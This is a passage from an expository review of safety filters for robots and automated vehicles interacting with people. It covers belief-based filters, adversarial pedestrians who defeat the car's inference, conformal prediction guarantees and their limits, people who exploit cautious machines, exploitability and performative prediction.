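The worst-case person in this game can also exploit the car's beliefs by keeping it uncertain. With the illustrative numbers above, a forward speed of exactly 2 m/s is equally probable for both types, so observing it doesn't change the car's belief. Alternating between 1 and 3 m/s also works, because each observation cancels the effect of the one before. Hu and colleagues trained a simulated opponent to cause failures, and it learned to alternate between pedestrian and Segway movements. In Hu's 2026 example, the opponent likewise kept the car's belief close to even.

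As long as both types stay above the threshold, this deception delays the car but does not invalidate the guarantee, because the filter still accounts for a Segway. Deceiving the car into ruling out the true type is more dangerous. A rider who rolls at 1 m/s until the Segway type drops below the threshold, and then accelerates to 8 m/s, violates the inference hypothesis.

Hu and colleagues point out that their filter never discards a type permanently and restores it as soon as its probability recovers. But in the two-type example, no speed within the pedestrian's limits makes a Segway more probable. The filter can restore the Segway type only after the person exceeds 2 m/s, when the car may already be too close.

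### What happens when the inference fails

The 2023 experiments measured this risk by letting some simulated people take actions that the filter had ruled out. The first experiment used a crossing simplified enough to solve on a grid. It tested each filter from 1,000 random starts and counted hitting the person or leaving the road as a failure.

| Types the filter prepares for | Failures when the hypothesis holds | Failures when people violate it | Average time when it holds |
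|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable type only | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Types above the threshold now | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| All types, always | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |
| Types above the threshold now or later (belief in the game) | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |

The belief-space filter took 25 per cent less time than the filter designed for every possibility, and was just as safe while the hypothesis held. When people's behaviour violated the hypothesis, the belief-space filter lost most of its advantage over the simpler threshold filter.

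In the full 18-number version, Hu and colleagues had to approximate the value function with neural networks. The belief-space filter failed in 5.7 per cent of trials against an adversary who respected the hypothesis and in 36.4 per cent against one who could violate it. The filter designed for every type failed in 8.1 per cent of trials against the second adversary, but 84 per cent of its trials ended in either a failure or a time-out. With simulated people who were simply heading for a goal, somewhat erratically, the belief-space filter failed in 0.5 per cent of trials, compared with 5.2 per cent for the filter designed for every type.

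Hu's 2026 paper reports a safe rate of 94.3 per cent and a completion rate of 99.8 per cent for the belief-space filter, compared with 77.7 and 37.6 per cent for a filter without beliefs. The safe rates and the 2023 failure rates of 5.7 and 22.3 per cent add up to exactly 100, so the two papers probably describe the same trials, and the later figures shouldn't count as a replication. The completion rates seem to count only time-outs as incomplete. If crashes count too, the 2023 figures give completion rates of 94.1 and 15.4 per cent. Both filters are learned approximations. An exact worst-case filter would never fail from a state in its safe set, so the comparison does not show that narrowing the bound makes an exact filter safer.

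Suppose the person with the walking frame in the corridor is in fact pushing it to a colleague, and speeds up to 1.6 m/s when the gap is 2.25 m. That is 1.65 m less than the 3.9 m the robot needed. They collide after about 0.7 s, when the robot has only just begun to brake and is still moving at 1.1 m/s. If the person had sped up while the gap was well above 3.9 m, the robot could have corrected its mistake in time.

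A robot can also use inference without making safety depend on it. In *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021), the planner uses Bayesian predictions to choose an efficient path, while the safety filter still guards against every action in the full bound. The planner also predicts when the filter would intervene and avoids those situations when it can. In simulated motorway driving with recorded human trajectories, this improved performance by at least 16 per cent on average over a planner that ignored the filter. A corridor robot built this way would still brake at 3.9 m, so a wrong inference would cause only an abrupt stop and some delay.

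### From test runs to a guarantee

If safety does depend on inference, a designer needs to know how often the inference fails. Conformal prediction can provide such a figure without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of people's behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the basic version for forecasts of people's paths:

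1. Record N encounters. For each, note the largest distance, at any moment, between the person's predicted and actual positions.
2. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it r.
3. In the next encounter, treat every point within r of the predicted position as a place where the person might be.

The person then stays within r of the forecast with probability at least 1 − α. The proof requires the N + 1 encounters to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(N + 1). With 99 recorded encounters, r is the 95th smallest error for α = 5 per cent and the largest error for α = 1 per cent. With fewer than 99 encounters, the method can't give a finite distance for α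 = 1 per cent.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) notes that this probability is an average over all the sets of encounters the designer might have recorded. A designer usually has only one set, which may be unrepresentative. With 99 encounters and a target of 95 per cent, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the true probability for that set is below 91 per cent.

The same reasoning can certify the whole robot, and it underlies Lin and Bansal's test for neural filters, which counts failures in simulated runs. If a robot fails in 1 per cent of independent runs, its chance of completing 1,000 without a failure is

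0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If a robot fails in more than 1 per cent of encounters, the chance that it completes a thousand runs without a failure, and so misleads its testers, is below about 4 in 100,000. A robot that passes the test may still fail in up to 1 per cent of encounters.

Hu ran 20,000 simulations of the road crossing, each lasting up to 10 s, against a fixed, trained adversary. The car failed in 438 of them, which certifies a safe rate of 97.34 per cent with an error probability of 1 in 100,000. The inference hypothesis was false in 475 runs, and 338 of those ended in failure. The car failed in about 0.5 per cent of the other 19,525 runs.

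Hu therefore trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict whether the inference would hold. If it predicts that the inference will fail, the car hands control to a human driver or switches to a more conservative filter than the belief-space one. The classifier rejected 4.67 per cent of starts in a separate test. Of 20,000 new runs from accepted starts, 107 failed, and the certified safe rate rose to 99.21 per cent. The inference was wrong in 101 of the 107 failed runs.

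Part of this improvement comes from excluding difficult cases from the count. Assuming the classifier would have rejected the same share of the original 20,000 starts, about a third of the rejected runs would have ended in failure. The certificate does not cover how a driver or a backup filter would handle the rejected starts. As an alternative, Hu required a larger safety value before accepting a start, but this raised the certified rate only to 98.7 per cent and rejected many more harmless cases.

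### What must stay the same

The percentages carry over to real use only if real encounters come from the same distribution as the test runs. That requires the same mix of starting positions and people, the same robot software, runs of the same length, and people who respond to the robot in the same way. Percentages from a thousand runs with alert adults therefore wouldn't carry over to a children's ward, and those from ten-second runs wouldn't carry over to a full day's work.

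Hu assumes that the actions of the robot and the person do not change the distribution of their encounters. Forecasts calibrated from recordings made without the filter need this assumption. When the test runs already include the filter and people's reactions to it, it is enough to assume the weaker condition that the combined behaviour of robot and people stays the same after testing.

As with any such test, the guarantee covers only the behaviour simulated in the runs, which in this case came from one adversary. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures. The 2023 result of 0.5 per cent for people heading for a goal supports this, but only for simulated people.

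Changing the robot's policy breaks exchangeability even if the people are the same. Suppose a corridor robot drives at 0.5 m/s while its designers record how far people stray from the forecast. Most people walk straight past, so r is small. The designers rely on this small r to let the robot drive at 1.5 m/s, but people start to jump aside, and the errors recorded at the lower speed no longer describe the new encounters. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the margin determines how the robot drives, which in turn determines the margin it needs.

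More caution can have the same effect. Binny and Dixit describe designers who calibrate a robot without a safety margin and then add one. Other agents respond to the extra distance the robot keeps, which changes the distribution again. Binny and Dixit propose recording new encounters with the updated robot, recalculating the margin and repeating until the margin settles.

Suppose the robot needs a margin of 0.4 m plus half the margin it used in the previous round. Starting from zero, the margins are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 m, and they approach 0.8 m. If people reacted so strongly that each extra centimetre of margin in one round required more than an extra centimetre in the next, the margin would never settle. Binny and Dixit prove that the margin converges when this feedback factor is below one. In simulations with two and three agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6 per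 cent over other conformal methods. Until the margin settles, each round uses a margin calibrated for the robot's behaviour in the previous round.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every round. They assume that a small change in the robot's actions shifts a person's path by at most β_T times the largest change in any action, where β_T depends on the length of the encounter and on how sensitive people are to the robot. The next round's margin is the newly measured r plus this maximum shift.

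The assumption excludes some ordinary behaviour. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait if a car is two seconds away and cross if it is slightly further off, so a tiny change in the car's speed can move the pedestrian's path by several metres. The method also needs a safe margin for the first round. To keep failures below 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, it needs more than 920 runs in every round before its formula gives any margin.

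None of these repairs deals with a person who keeps adapting while the robot stays the same. If hospital staff learn over a month that the robot always stops, their encounters with it in week four differ from those in week one. Fresh data can show the change, but only after the robot has encountered the new behaviour.

### Adjusting the margin to the situation

In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) vary the robot's caution from moment to moment. Like the stricter rule in the indoor patrol trial, their filter allows an action only if the safety margin will not shrink too quickly. To check this, the robot has to predict the person's next action, so the predicted safety score may be wrong. The filter therefore subtracts a buffer λ from the score and allows the action only if the result is at least zero.

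Conformal risk control chooses λ by the average size of the errors that exceed it, whereas ordinary conformal prediction limits how often errors exceed a margin. For each calibration case, the loss is

loss = max{ 0, |true score − predicted score| − λ }

The method picks the smallest λ that keeps a weighted average of this loss, with a small correction, at or below a chosen level (here 0.01). A neural network then learns to predict a suitable λ from the positions of the robot and the person, the distance between them, and other features of the situation.

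Gonzales and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for each time step separately. An eight-second run has 80 steps, so even if the robot met a safety target of 99 per cent at each step, 55 per cent of runs would include at least one violation, assuming the risks were independent.

They tested the filter in a simulated corridor, where a person approached head-on and randomly passed on the left or right, and in five crowd scenarios. They ran each scenario 100 times. In the table, a violation means the robot broke the safety constraint, whether or not it hit anyone.

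| Buffer | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: violations | Crowd: goal reached | Corridor: collisions | Corridor: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
| Adaptive | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |

The adaptive buffer prevented most collisions and still let the robot reach its goal in most runs. The fixed buffer prevented every collision in the corridor, but the robot usually failed to reach its goal. The adaptive buffer is a large practical improvement over no buffer, but it falls short of a guarantee. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed the 99 per cent target, which they attribute to errors in the network that predicts λ.

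They also warn that the method will perform worse if people's behaviour differs from the data. Their model of crowds came from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, so it could not include the ways people react specifically to robots. The robot's own policy also changed, because Gonzales and colleagues calibrated the buffer on runs with a filter that had no buffer, then used it in a filter that makes the robot drive more cautiously. Binny and Dixit describe this kind of change.

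## People who take advantage of a cautious machine

A robot's caution can also change people's habits. Once hospital staff know that the corridor robot always stops, a nurse who used to let it pass may walk across its path to save a few seconds. This is *exploitation*, in which a person gains something by acting on the knowledge that the machine will yield.

People also obstruct machines for other reasons. A saboteur wants the machine to fail. A protester who puts a traffic cone on a driverless taxi's bonnet wants to influence the company or the city. Children may enjoy making a robot stop. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes early field observations in which children discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors. These motives make no difference to a worst-case guarantee, but they affect which remedies work. The nurse will stop cutting in if it no longer saves time, but a protester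 may not care about the time.

Taking advantage of a cautious machine isn't necessarily wrong. Someone who steps onto a marked crossing because the car will stop may only be using a right of way that pedestrians are usually afraid to use.

### The crosswalk game

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used the game of chicken from game theory to study who yields at a crosswalk. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, the pedestrian and the car each benefit from going first, but a collision is bad for both. The payoffs below are illustrative and in seconds, with the pedestrian's listed first.

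| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −5 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10, −5 | −10, 0 |

The pedestrian's best choice depends on the probability q that the car won't stop. The pedestrian loses 1,000,000 × q seconds on average by crossing and 10 seconds by waiting, so crossing is better only if q is below 1 in 100,000. If one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, the average loss from crossing is 100 seconds and the pedestrian waits. If an automated car is certain to stop, q is zero and the pedestrian crosses.

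Millard-Ball's model produced the same reversal. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian yielded to a conventional car but asserted the right to cross in front of a self-driving one. Human drivers have an advantage in this game because they may be drunk or distracted.

A pedestrian can exploit any car that is known to be attentive and able to stop, even a purely selfish one. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) includes a version in which the pedestrian moves first and the car then decides whether to brake. With the payoffs above, a selfish car will brake once the pedestrian is on the road, because it loses 5 s by braking and 1,000,000 in a collision.

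Millard-Ball's blog post on the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports another of his conditions, that pedestrians can tell which cars are automated. If they can't, they have to judge by the average car. In the example, more than 90 per cent of cars would have to be automated before the average q fell below 1 in 100,000.

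### No harm and getting the job done

People usually expect a robot to harm nobody and to finish its task. The worst-case guarantees in the earlier sections cover only the first expectation. If someone stands in front of the corridor robot all afternoon, it will wait all afternoon, staying out of the failure set but not making its delivery.

If the action bound allows a person to block the corridor, no change to the robot's software can fix this, because a person can defeat any policy the robot follows. Guaranteeing that the robot finishes its task requires a further assumption, such as that people eventually move out of the way.

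People who exploit the robot's caution can also delay it without stopping it for good. At 1.5 m/s, a 60 m delivery takes 40 s. If someone cuts in and the robot stands still for 4 s, the stop adds about 5 s to the journey, including braking and speeding up again. Eight such stops double the journey time. The delay may do harm if the robot is carrying an urgent blood sample, but a failure set that contains only collisions does not include this.

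The promise of no harm is also at risk if it relies on norms of reasonable behaviour. Suppose the designer assumed that nobody would step into the robot's path less than 1.5 m ahead of it. If a nurse trusts the robot to stop, steps out 1.2 m ahead of it and stands there, the robot hits her at about 0.95 m/s. A filter designed for people who may walk in any direction at 1.6 m/s would have slowed the robot before it got that close to her. When people exploit the robot's caution, they violate the norm-based assumption more often, but the filter's guarantee still holds.

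### Habits that change with experience

Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, argue that worst-case control can become less safe, as well as less efficient, when people exploit it. Their model comes from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads through a population if it earns more than the alternatives. In each encounter, the person and the automated vehicle are each either cautious or aggressive, and each combination has a reward for each side and a probability of a crash. They assume that people respond only to the rewards, because crashes are too rare to judge from experience.

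The rewards are those of a game of chicken, in which a player does better by being aggressive towards a cautious partner and cautious towards an aggressive one. If the vehicles are always cautious, aggression always brings people a higher reward, and the share of cautious people falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a mixture of three standard models of how people switch strategies.

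The change makes encounters more dangerous in some situations but not in others. The figures below come from the paper's simulation of two vehicles meeting on a narrow road with gravel at the sides. The automated vehicle is cautious throughout, and the rewards of both sides are added together.

| Type and typical situation | Crashes per 10,000 encounters: people cautious | Crashes: people aggressive | Total reward: people cautious | Total reward: people aggressive |
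|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: junction with stop signs | 7.8 | 10.9 | 131.0 | 114.7 |
| B: narrow road with hazards such as falling rock | 14.7 | 13.4 | 107.1 | 68.7 |
| C: lane change | 5.8 | 7.3 | 120.6 | 136.1 |
| D: lane change at high speed | 5.7 | 4.4 | 112.3 | 138.1 |

Exploitation worsens both safety and performance only in type A. In type D it improves both, because one vehicle going first is quicker and safer than two vehicles slowing down. The paper's conclusion that exploitation reduces overall safety therefore holds for types A and C but not for B and D.

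Zhang and colleagues propose a vehicle that is sometimes aggressive. Given their rewards for type A, it should be cautious in about 74 per cent of encounters and aggressive in the rest. People then get the same reward whether they are cautious or aggressive. Whenever too few people are cautious, the vehicle becomes slightly more aggressive, which makes caution more rewarding, and eventually everyone is cautious. The crash rate falls to about 8.6 per 10,000 and the total reward rises to about 127. However, the change mostly transfers time and convenience from people to vehicles, as the average person's reward drops from 96.8 to about 53 while the vehicle's rises from 17.9 to about 74.

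The comparison also depends on how the simulation defines "worst-case control". The cautious vehicle always keeps its distance from the other vehicle, so an aggressive driver can force it onto the gravel, where it may crash. At least part of the added danger therefore comes from a hazard that the controller ignores. A worst-case controller that counted gravel crashes as failures would have to slow or stop the vehicle before it ran out of safe road. The study shows how a filter that prevents one kind of accident can lead people to cause another, but it doesn't contradict the induction proof for safety filters.

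The people in the model are also unrestrained by manners or fear of the police, and they have unlimited time to learn. Exploitation is bound to spread under those assumptions and rewards, so the proof is not evidence that real people behave this way. The proposed remedy also weakens the safety guarantees. The vehicle ignores its safety distance in about a quarter of type A encounters, and the person it meets may be a child who has never exploited a vehicle's caution.

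### Threats without collisions

Soni and Fox (2026) explore a milder threat in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. In their model, Sequential Chicken, the pedestrian and the vehicle approach the crossing point in steps, each choosing at every step whether to go slow or fast. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. Since people dislike a vehicle coming very close, the vehicle could replace a tiny risk of collision with a larger risk of this discomfort.

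They tried the model on a real vehicle, limited to 0.2 m/s. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times, taking small steps from tile to tile to keep their pace slow too. In conflicts, the pedestrian won 57 per cent of the time. The model fitted the pedestrians' choices best when sharing a small area with the vehicle was as bad for them as losing 3 s. The vehicle's own program used 100 s. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding closeness rather than injury, and may have trusted the person on board, who could cut the power.

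The operator made three emergency stops. Each time, the participant reported testing the operator deliberately and said they would have been less aggressive without this protection. The experiment did not compare the vehicle with one that always yields, so it can't show whether the threat reduces exploitation. If the 3 s figure applied to the crosswalk example, discomfort would not deter anyone from saving 10 s, even if the car caused it every time.

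### Exploitability

Game theorists use a precise measure of how vulnerable a policy is to an opponent who knows it. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the *value* V* is the average payoff that a player can secure with the best possible policy, whatever the opponent does. The *exploitability* of a policy π is

exploitability(π) = V* − min over opponent policies of J(π, opponent)

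where J is the average payoff. Suppose an attacker runs past a defender on the left or right, gaining 1 if the defender guesses wrong and losing 1 otherwise. Choosing a side by coin toss secures an average of zero, which is the value of the game. An attacker who goes left 70 per cent of the time averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 against a defender who always guards the left, so this policy has an exploitability of 0.4.

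By this measure, the car that always stops has zero exploitability. Suppose the pedestrian cares only about making the car lose. A car that always stops loses 5 s, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss, because this pedestrian would step in front of any car that might keep going. The value of the game is therefore −5, which is what the car that always stops gets. Being more assertive helps the car only against pedestrians who are afraid of a collision. Low exploitability therefore means that an adversary can't do much better against this policy than against the best one, but self-interested people may still take advantage of it every day.

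### A robot that plays to win

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tried to build robots that are both safe and hard to exploit. In their game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 m by 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot moving faster towards the other is at fault.

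The method first trains a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with the filter switched on, so the policy learns which moves the filter will change. The supporting theorem concerns *perfect* filters, which replace every unsafe action and leave every safe one alone:

1. Suppose both players have perfect filters and have reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing policy alone.
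2. Suppose one of them could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy.
3. A perfect filter would leave every action of that policy unchanged, so the player could have used it in the filtered game too.
4. This contradicts the equilibrium, so no such policy exists.

The result requires both players to keep to safe actions. A perfect filter would also protect the robot from reckless opponents, but the theorem doesn't rule out such opponents winning more often.

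Wu and colleagues compared their method with eight alternatives in simulation. Four were existing ways of training one policy for both safety and success, and the other four added the same filter to those policies after training. A game counts as safe if the robot commits no violation.

| Training method | Wins | Safe games | Wins with filter added | Safe games with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
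| Filter switched on during training | 76.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Training game ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Penalty for each violation | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Limit on violations, built into each update | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Limit on violations, with an adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter afterwards made every method safer but did little to improve win rates. In another version of the game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, it reduced the win rate of the method in the table's second row from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing moves that it had to override.

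They also estimated each policy's exploitability from its results against its strongest opponent in the tournament. Against the new method, that opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11 per cent of games, compared with 54 to 75 per cent for the alternatives. This may understate exploitability, because the tournament included only these nine methods, and an opponent trained specifically to beat the new policy might do better. Even with the filter, the robot committed a violation in one game in ten.

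In tests against a human, the robot played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. It succeeded in seven rounds in each role, with two safety violations as attacker and one as defender. The best alternative succeeded in five rounds as attacker and six as defender, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another alternative had no safety violations in ten rounds as defender, but it never stopped the human from scoring.

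### Behaviour around deployed machines

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides direct evidence that drivers behave differently around automated cars. It uses a dataset, introduced in 2021, of recordings made by cars from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. Drivers who cut in left a median gap of 7.58 m in front of a Waymo car, compared with 9.57 m in front of a human-driven car. The difference remained when the researchers compared cars at similar speeds.

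Such cut-ins break the rules that an RSS car relies on. With the parameters of the earlier example and a front car that can brake at 8 m/s², a car at the speeds typical of the Waymo cut-ins needs a gap of about 16 m. Cut-ins in front of human drivers were typically too close as well, at 9.57 m where the formula requires about 12 m, so drivers also break this rule around human-driven cars.

The shorter gaps are not clearly more dangerous. Gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of Waymo cars, at 9.1 per cent compared with 14.4 per cent. The car cutting in was also typically travelling about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was growing at that moment. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe drivers' intentions, and that cut-ins may differ because Waymo cars leave more room ahead.

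It isn't clear how much recognising an automated car affects the way people drive around it. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which drivers changed their behaviour only when they could see that the car was automated. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, cite another study in which being able to recognise the car made no difference to the gaps drivers left.

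Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people who regularly encounter driverless cars in American cities. Being more cautious and letting the car pass were among the most common responses. Some people took advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or crossing recklessly in front of them. The researchers also review earlier studies that describe sabotage and bullying. Interviews can show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often a car encounters it.

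Some people help cautious machines. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot that showed passers-by when it was uncertain, reports that people stepped in to help 29 times in 15.5 hours. The researchers had designed the robot to invite help, so the count is weak evidence of how people treat ordinary delivery robots. Wang et al. (2022) analysed long-term video of an automated vehicle in shared pedestrian areas and found responses ranging from adjusting one's path to helping the vehicle, as well as some critical situations. A model that assumes everyone learns to exploit caution, or that everyone cooperates, would be inaccurate because some people help and some drivers cut in.

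Millard-Ball suggests that cities could also intervene, either by fencing off roads and enforcing jaywalking laws to keep traffic moving, or by accepting slower cars and giving pedestrians more of the street. Changing Lanes' opinion piece *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* expresses doubt that enforcement is politically possible, since several American states and cities have decriminalised jaywalking, and hope that social disapproval will work instead.

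Driverless taxis may not be as yielding as the crosswalk game assumes. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in a week that didn't stop when he tried to cross. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo wants its cars to be assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable. If a car sometimes keeps going, pedestrians have a reason to wait again. But those who learned from earlier cars that they could safely step out may keep doing so until they find out the software has changed.

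## The fixed dataset and people who react to the model

The usual evidence that a classifier is safe is its error rate on a fixed set of past cases. That rate may not apply to people who have since learned how the classifier decides, because they can change their behaviour and leave its designers with misleading data. Pedestrians face the reverse problem when the software in a driverless taxi changes, because their experience of the old version can mislead them.

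### What a held-out test set guarantees

Designers keep some cases back during training and use them to test the finished model. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 10,000 such cases wrong, an observed error rate of 1 per cent. If the n test cases are independent draws from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more:

P(true rate − observed rate ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

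The right-hand side is 5 per cent when t = √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0122, so the true error rate is below about 2.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This margin is smaller than the 1.4 points in the first section because it only covers the case where the true rate is above the observed one. An exact calculation for this case lowers the limit to about 1.2 per cent, but Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and also works for other bounded measures of error.

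The guarantee does not depend on how the classifier works, so it covers even a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the designers finalized the network before they looked at the test cases. If they try 100 versions on the same test set and keep the best, the margin grows from 1.2 to just under 2 percentage points.

However, the guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same distribution, so the people who produce the data must not react to the model. The review *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes this as assuming "an immutable data-generating process". *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) calls the assumption that training and test data are independent and identically distributed "fundamentally untrue of the physical world". A robot's data change because of its own actions, the actions of others and changes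 in the world.

A weaker guarantee still holds if someone can limit the size of the change. If at most 5 per cent of later cases depart from the tested distribution, the error rate is at most 2.2 + 5 = 7.2 per cent. But the test set doesn't show whether that share is 5 per cent or 50.

### Drift, reaction and gaming

The distribution can *drift*, meaning that it changes for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, a fraud detector trained before a new payment service launches will encounter transactions unlike any in its training data. This change would have happened even if nobody had deployed the detector.

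Deploying a model can also change people's behaviour or circumstances without anyone trying to influence a decision. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers switch to a route forecast to be clear and fill it up.

*Gaming* is a reaction in which people deliberately change their recorded features to get a favourable decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can buy a large number of books that nobody reads. Designers can often predict the direction of gaming from what people want, which is harder with other reactions.

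Any of these changes could raise the classifier's error rate from 1 to 4 per cent, and the error rate alone would not show which one had happened. The cause matters because retraining on fresh data is a sensible response to drift that the model did not cause, but people who react to the model may react to the retrained one too. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) aims to detect drift caused by the model's own predictions in data that arrive in a continuous stream.

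*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to detect *outcome performativity*, where the probability of an outcome depends on both a person's features x and the prediction ŷ that the person receives. For example, a hospital could show doctors a risk score for a random half of similar patients. If the two halves fared differently, the score must have affected the outcome. The test raises an ethical problem if it means withholding a useful warning.

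### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because a published forecast would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, at least one forecast satisfies

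R(ŷ) = ŷ

and so comes true after publication. On a graph, the curve R starts at or above the diagonal when ŷ = 0 and ends at or below it when ŷ = 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

Decisions with a cut-off can break the continuity. Suppose that patients with a certain symptom have a 30 per cent risk of deteriorating without treatment and a 10 per cent risk with it, and that a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20 per cent. If the model predicts 30 per cent, the hospital treats these patients and their risk falls to 10 per cent, but if it predicts 10 per cent, they go untreated and their risk is 30 per cent, so no single prediction is correct. If the hospital retrains the model after each round, the predictions alternate between 30 and 10 per cent, and with every second model the hospital withholds treatment from patients who need it.

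### Retraining and the distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this reasoning into machine learning in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction* (2020). They replaced the fixed distribution D with a *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The fixed-dataset assumption is the special case where D(θ) is the same for every θ.

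The map's *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly people react to a change in the model. For any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose a video platform forecasts how many thousand views each new video will get, and promotes videos according to the forecast. A video gets 1,000 views on average without promotion, and each forecast view brings in another half a view:

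mean outcome = 1 + 0.5 × prediction

The sensitivity is 0.5. If the platform starts with a forecast of zero and sets each new forecast to the mean of the latest data, the next forecasts are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. At 2, the forecast matches the views that result from the promotion. If each forecast view brought in 1.2 more views, the forecasts would grow without limit.

| Round of retraining | Forecast with sensitivity 0.5 | Forecast with sensitivity 1.2 |
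|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

With a sensitivity of 1.2, the only forecast that would come true is −5, but a video can't have negative views, and retraining moves the forecast further from that value. On a real platform, the growth would end when the video ran out of viewers.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence. It uses two properties of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope changes when the data change. Retraining converges to a single model if

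ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are equal, so the sensitivity ε has to be below 1. The feedback factor in Binny and Dixit's safety margins has the same limit.

Retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people react to it. They also show that retraining comes close to the right model when designers see only a sample from each distribution, as is realistic, but their theorem requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

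Designers can also choose whether to deploy each small update immediately or first collect more data under the old model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that immediate deployment works well when people react weakly to the model, but that the model converges faster if designers wait when reactions are strong. Waiting also exposes people to fewer versions of the model.

### A stable model can be a poor one

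A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Designers can check this by testing whether retraining on current data lowers the loss. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment. Current data cannot establish this, because they don't show how people would respond to a different model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

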